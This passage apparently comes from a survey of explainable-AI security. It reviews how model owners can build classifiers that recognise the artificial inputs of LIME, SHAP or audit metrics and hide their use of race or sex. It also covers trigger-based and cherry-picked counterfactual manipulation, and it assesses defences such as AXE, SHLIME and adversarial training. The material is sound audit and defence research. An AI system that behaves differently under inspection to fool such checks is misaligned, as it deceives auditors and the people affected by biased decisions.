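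Several defences make the artificial inputs harder to recognise. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes one that generates more realistic artificial inputs for LIME and SHAP, and another that fills in SHAP's missing features with statistically similar substitutes. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), Carmichael and Scheirer instead look for predictions that are abnormal for the given input. Their method detected the attack on several datasets and made the explanations more accurate. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its artificial inputs are more realistic.

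Carmichael and Scheirer did not test an attacker who uses the manipulation only occasionally, and they cite other work that found rare manipulations hard to detect. Their approach may also miss the attacks by Hegde and colleagues, in which the model treats all inputs alike and changes probabilities without changing labels.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit the different weaknesses of LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped the product would resist manipulation for as long as LIME does and then fail as gradually as SHAP.

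On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. LIME alone began to fail sharply at about the same point. The combined explanation therefore improves on LIME mainly above that score, when the attacker recognises artificial inputs well.

Multiplication is an odd way to combine the two methods, because a zero from either one removes the feature. Suppose an attack on LIME results in a weight of 0 for race and 0.42 for a decoy, while SHAP correctly gives them 0.40 and 0. Both products are zero, so the combined explanation omits both features. An examiner would learn more by comparing the two explanations.

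SHLIME only needs to query the model. Chauhan and colleagues tested it against attackers who had prepared for LIME or SHAP, but not against one who had prepared for SHLIME itself. They consider this the main limit on their results. They also did not compare how well SHLIME, LIME and SHAP explain unmanipulated models.

### Testing an explanation on real records

Comparing explanations with each other cannot show which one is right. Two common metrics, PGI and PGU, instead compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. PGI changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, so a high value is good. PGU does the same with the lowest-ranked features, so a low value is good.

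However, both metrics query the model on artificial inputs, just as LIME and SHAP do. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that, with a suitable choice of changes, PGI favours exactly the explanation that LIME or SHAP would give. A classifier that fools the explanation method can therefore also fool the metric.

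Rawal, Fu and colleagues designed AXE to avoid artificial inputs. They reason that a good explanation should name the features that best predict the model's output. AXE tests this in four steps:

1. For record $x_i$, take the $n$ features with the largest scores in its explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the $k$ real records that are most similar to $x_i$ on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for $x_i$.
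4. Repeat for all $v$ records and calculate the share of correct guesses.

With $\hat y_i$ for the guess and $m(x_i)$ for the model's prediction, the score is

$$\mathrm{AXE}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=m(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose the real records lie in four equal groups around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For the record (2, 2), a correct explanation names the first feature. The nearest records on that feature come from the groups at (2, 2) and (2, −2), where the model predicts 1, so guessing the model's prediction from them gives the correct answer. A false explanation names the second feature. The nearest records on that feature come from the groups at (2, 2) and (−2, 2), where the model predicts 1 for half the records and 0 for the other half, so the guess is no better than chance.

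If PGI changes the first feature in this example from 2 to 1.5, the model still predicts 1, so both explanations score zero and PGI doesn't distinguish them. A change large enough to reverse the prediction will often create a record unlike any real one.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues recreated Slack and colleagues' classifier in ten versions on the same three datasets. They wrote the explanations by hand. The correct ones listed the sensitive feature as most important, and the false ones listed a decoy that the attacker wanted to appear instead. A metric passed if it scored the correct explanations higher than the false ones. AXE passed all ten tests, PGI failed three and PGU failed seven.

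AXE gave the correct explanations scores of 0.955 to 1. The false ones scored 0.68 to 0.77, and explanations that named some other feature scored 0.53 to 0.79. An examiner who sees only a score of 0.75 therefore cannot tell whether the explanation is false or whether the model combines many features, none of which predicts much alone. The check works better for comparing explanations. An examiner who suspects racial bias can write an explanation that names race and see whether it scores higher than the one the owner supplied.

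The test was also unusually favourable because each classifier used only the sensitive feature to classify real people, so that feature was almost enough to predict every decision. A model that combined race with income and age would produce smaller differences.

AXE needs real records and the model's predictions for them, but no access to the model's internals. It is therefore one of the few checks suitable for an outside examiner facing a permanent manipulation. It should also work against Hegde and colleagues' attacks on LIME, since it uses only the labels of real records, although nobody seems to have tested this.

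If given triggered records, AXE might also detect other attacks. In the credit card model by Fang and Choromanska, the explanation for a triggered customer ranks sex highest. Customers of the same sex have mixed credit decisions, so AXE's guess would often be wrong. In an explanation-preserving attack, the normal-looking explanation would lead AXE to neighbours with normal predictions, which would conflict with the prediction forced by the trigger. This is only inference, and an unmanipulated model would also produce some wrong guesses near its decision boundary.

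Rawal and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects AXE to be used. Such an attacker could choose a decoy closely related to the sensitive feature. Suppose a model decides by race alone, the data contain two racial groups of equal size, and a postcode category matches race for 95% of each group. An explanation that names the postcode would then score about 0.95, almost as high as one that names race. If the match were perfect, the scores would be equal. The projection by Anders and colleagues has the same weakness.

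AXE was also designed for tables, not images. Two photographs with similar values in a few pixels may have nothing else in common, so the model's prediction for one is little help in guessing its prediction for the other.

### Selectively chosen explanations

An owner can mislead an examiner without manipulating the model, by choosing among several true explanations. This is especially easy with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected loan applicant that the model would have accepted her with an extra €10,000 of income and two more years of work, but withhold its finding that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man.

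*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* calls an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the criterion the provider actually uses. If the lender prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, then the one about gender is better and hiding it is cherry-picking. How easily an auditor can detect this depends on access:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
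|---|---|
| Model, code, random seeds and stated criterion | whether the stated procedure produces the reported explanations |
| Some of these | whether the explanations are plausible results of the procedure |
| Explanations only | almost nothing, unless they contradict a known limit of the model |

Even with the first level of access, an auditor can miss manipulation. The researchers generated ten possible explanations per person for a model trained on the Adult income dataset, then simulated a provider who avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the smallest overall change, the auditor could see that explanations with smaller changes existed. When the provider claimed to change the fewest features, the auditor found no discrepancy for the first ten people, because many explanations tied. There were discrepancies for eight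 of the first 100 people. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 people at random would find nothing about 42% of the time.

Random variation can hide the selection from an auditor with less access. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs with the same random seeds. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. For those pairs, an auditor who judged quality only by this measure would have preferred the explanations that hid the model's use of sensitive features.

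Explanations alone can expose a dishonest provider in special cases. For example, if the provider claims to use a linear model but the explanations imply a rule that no linear model can express, either that claim or the explanations must be false. If the model, the explanation method and the criterion are all unrestricted, detection is provably impossible.

Reproducing a run proves only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. The provider may have tried other seeds or settings without reporting them. The paper therefore recommends that regulators or industries set the method, criterion and seeds in advance. This seems more promising than looking for signs of selection afterwards.

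That would still not stop an owner from manipulating the model itself. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models whose counterfactuals require about equally large changes from a protected group and from everyone else. But if the owner slightly alters the records of people outside the protected group in a particular way, the search finds much smaller changes that would get them the better outcome.

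With one common search method, the average cost was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others, but the small change reduced the others' average to 1.8. With three other methods, the change reduced the cost by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of ordinary models. The small change works much like a trigger, so an auditor could reproduce every explanation for ordinary records and find nothing wrong.

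In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model reasons fairly. This claim about certification does not rule out catching a particular false explanation, as AXE did, but it is a good reason not to treat a passed check as a certificate.

### Why a stable explanation can still be false

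Another possible check is to change an image slightly and see whether its explanation changes. Hahnemann and colleagues studied how to make models pass this check. They attacked the Grad-CAM maps of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. They then tested whether adversarial training protects the maps.

Ordinary adversarial training, which does not use explanations, worked surprisingly well. The attacker tried to turn the explanation map into a square while keeping the prediction correct. Seven people had judged sample maps to set the threshold for success. The attacks had a 0% success rate against three standard versions of adversarial training, even though the researchers optimised the attacks again for each protected model.

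The protection lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. Two defences designed for explanations, ATEX and CRC, failed against the same attack. X-TRADES, an explanation-aware version of adversarial training, resisted it while keeping 88% accuracy, but that network classified only 3% of images correctly under a dual attack. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations so well.

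These results concern altered inputs, not altered models. An honest developer can use adversarial training to make explanations harder to disturb, but a buyer cannot infer from stable explanations that the developer was honest. Hahnemann and colleagues measure stability by

$$\mathrm{Vul}=\mathbb E\big[d(h(\tilde x),h(x))\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the map of the original image, $h(\tilde x)$ the map of the attacked image and $d$ their difference. They point out that a model with the same map for every image would score a perfect zero, although its maps would be meaningless. A permanent manipulation that always highlights the picture frame comes close to this. An attacker can also preserve a network's resistance to altered inputs, as Heo and colleagues did.

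Stability tests are no better at finding triggers. A white square or a photo filter changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a search limited to tiny changes around ordinary images would never reach an image with the trigger.

Hahnemann and colleagues also compare the protected model's maps with its maps from before protection, to detect maps that are stable but meaningless. For the three standard versions, the average difference was at most 0.047. This comparison works for developers who trust their original model, but a buyer who received a manipulated model has no trustworthy maps to compare with.

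A buyer could instead try to remove a manipulation by applying adversarial training to the received model. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the choice of adversarial training version could matter. The explanation-aware versions by Hahnemann and colleagues penalise any departure from the starting model's maps, so they would help to preserve those maps if they were already false.
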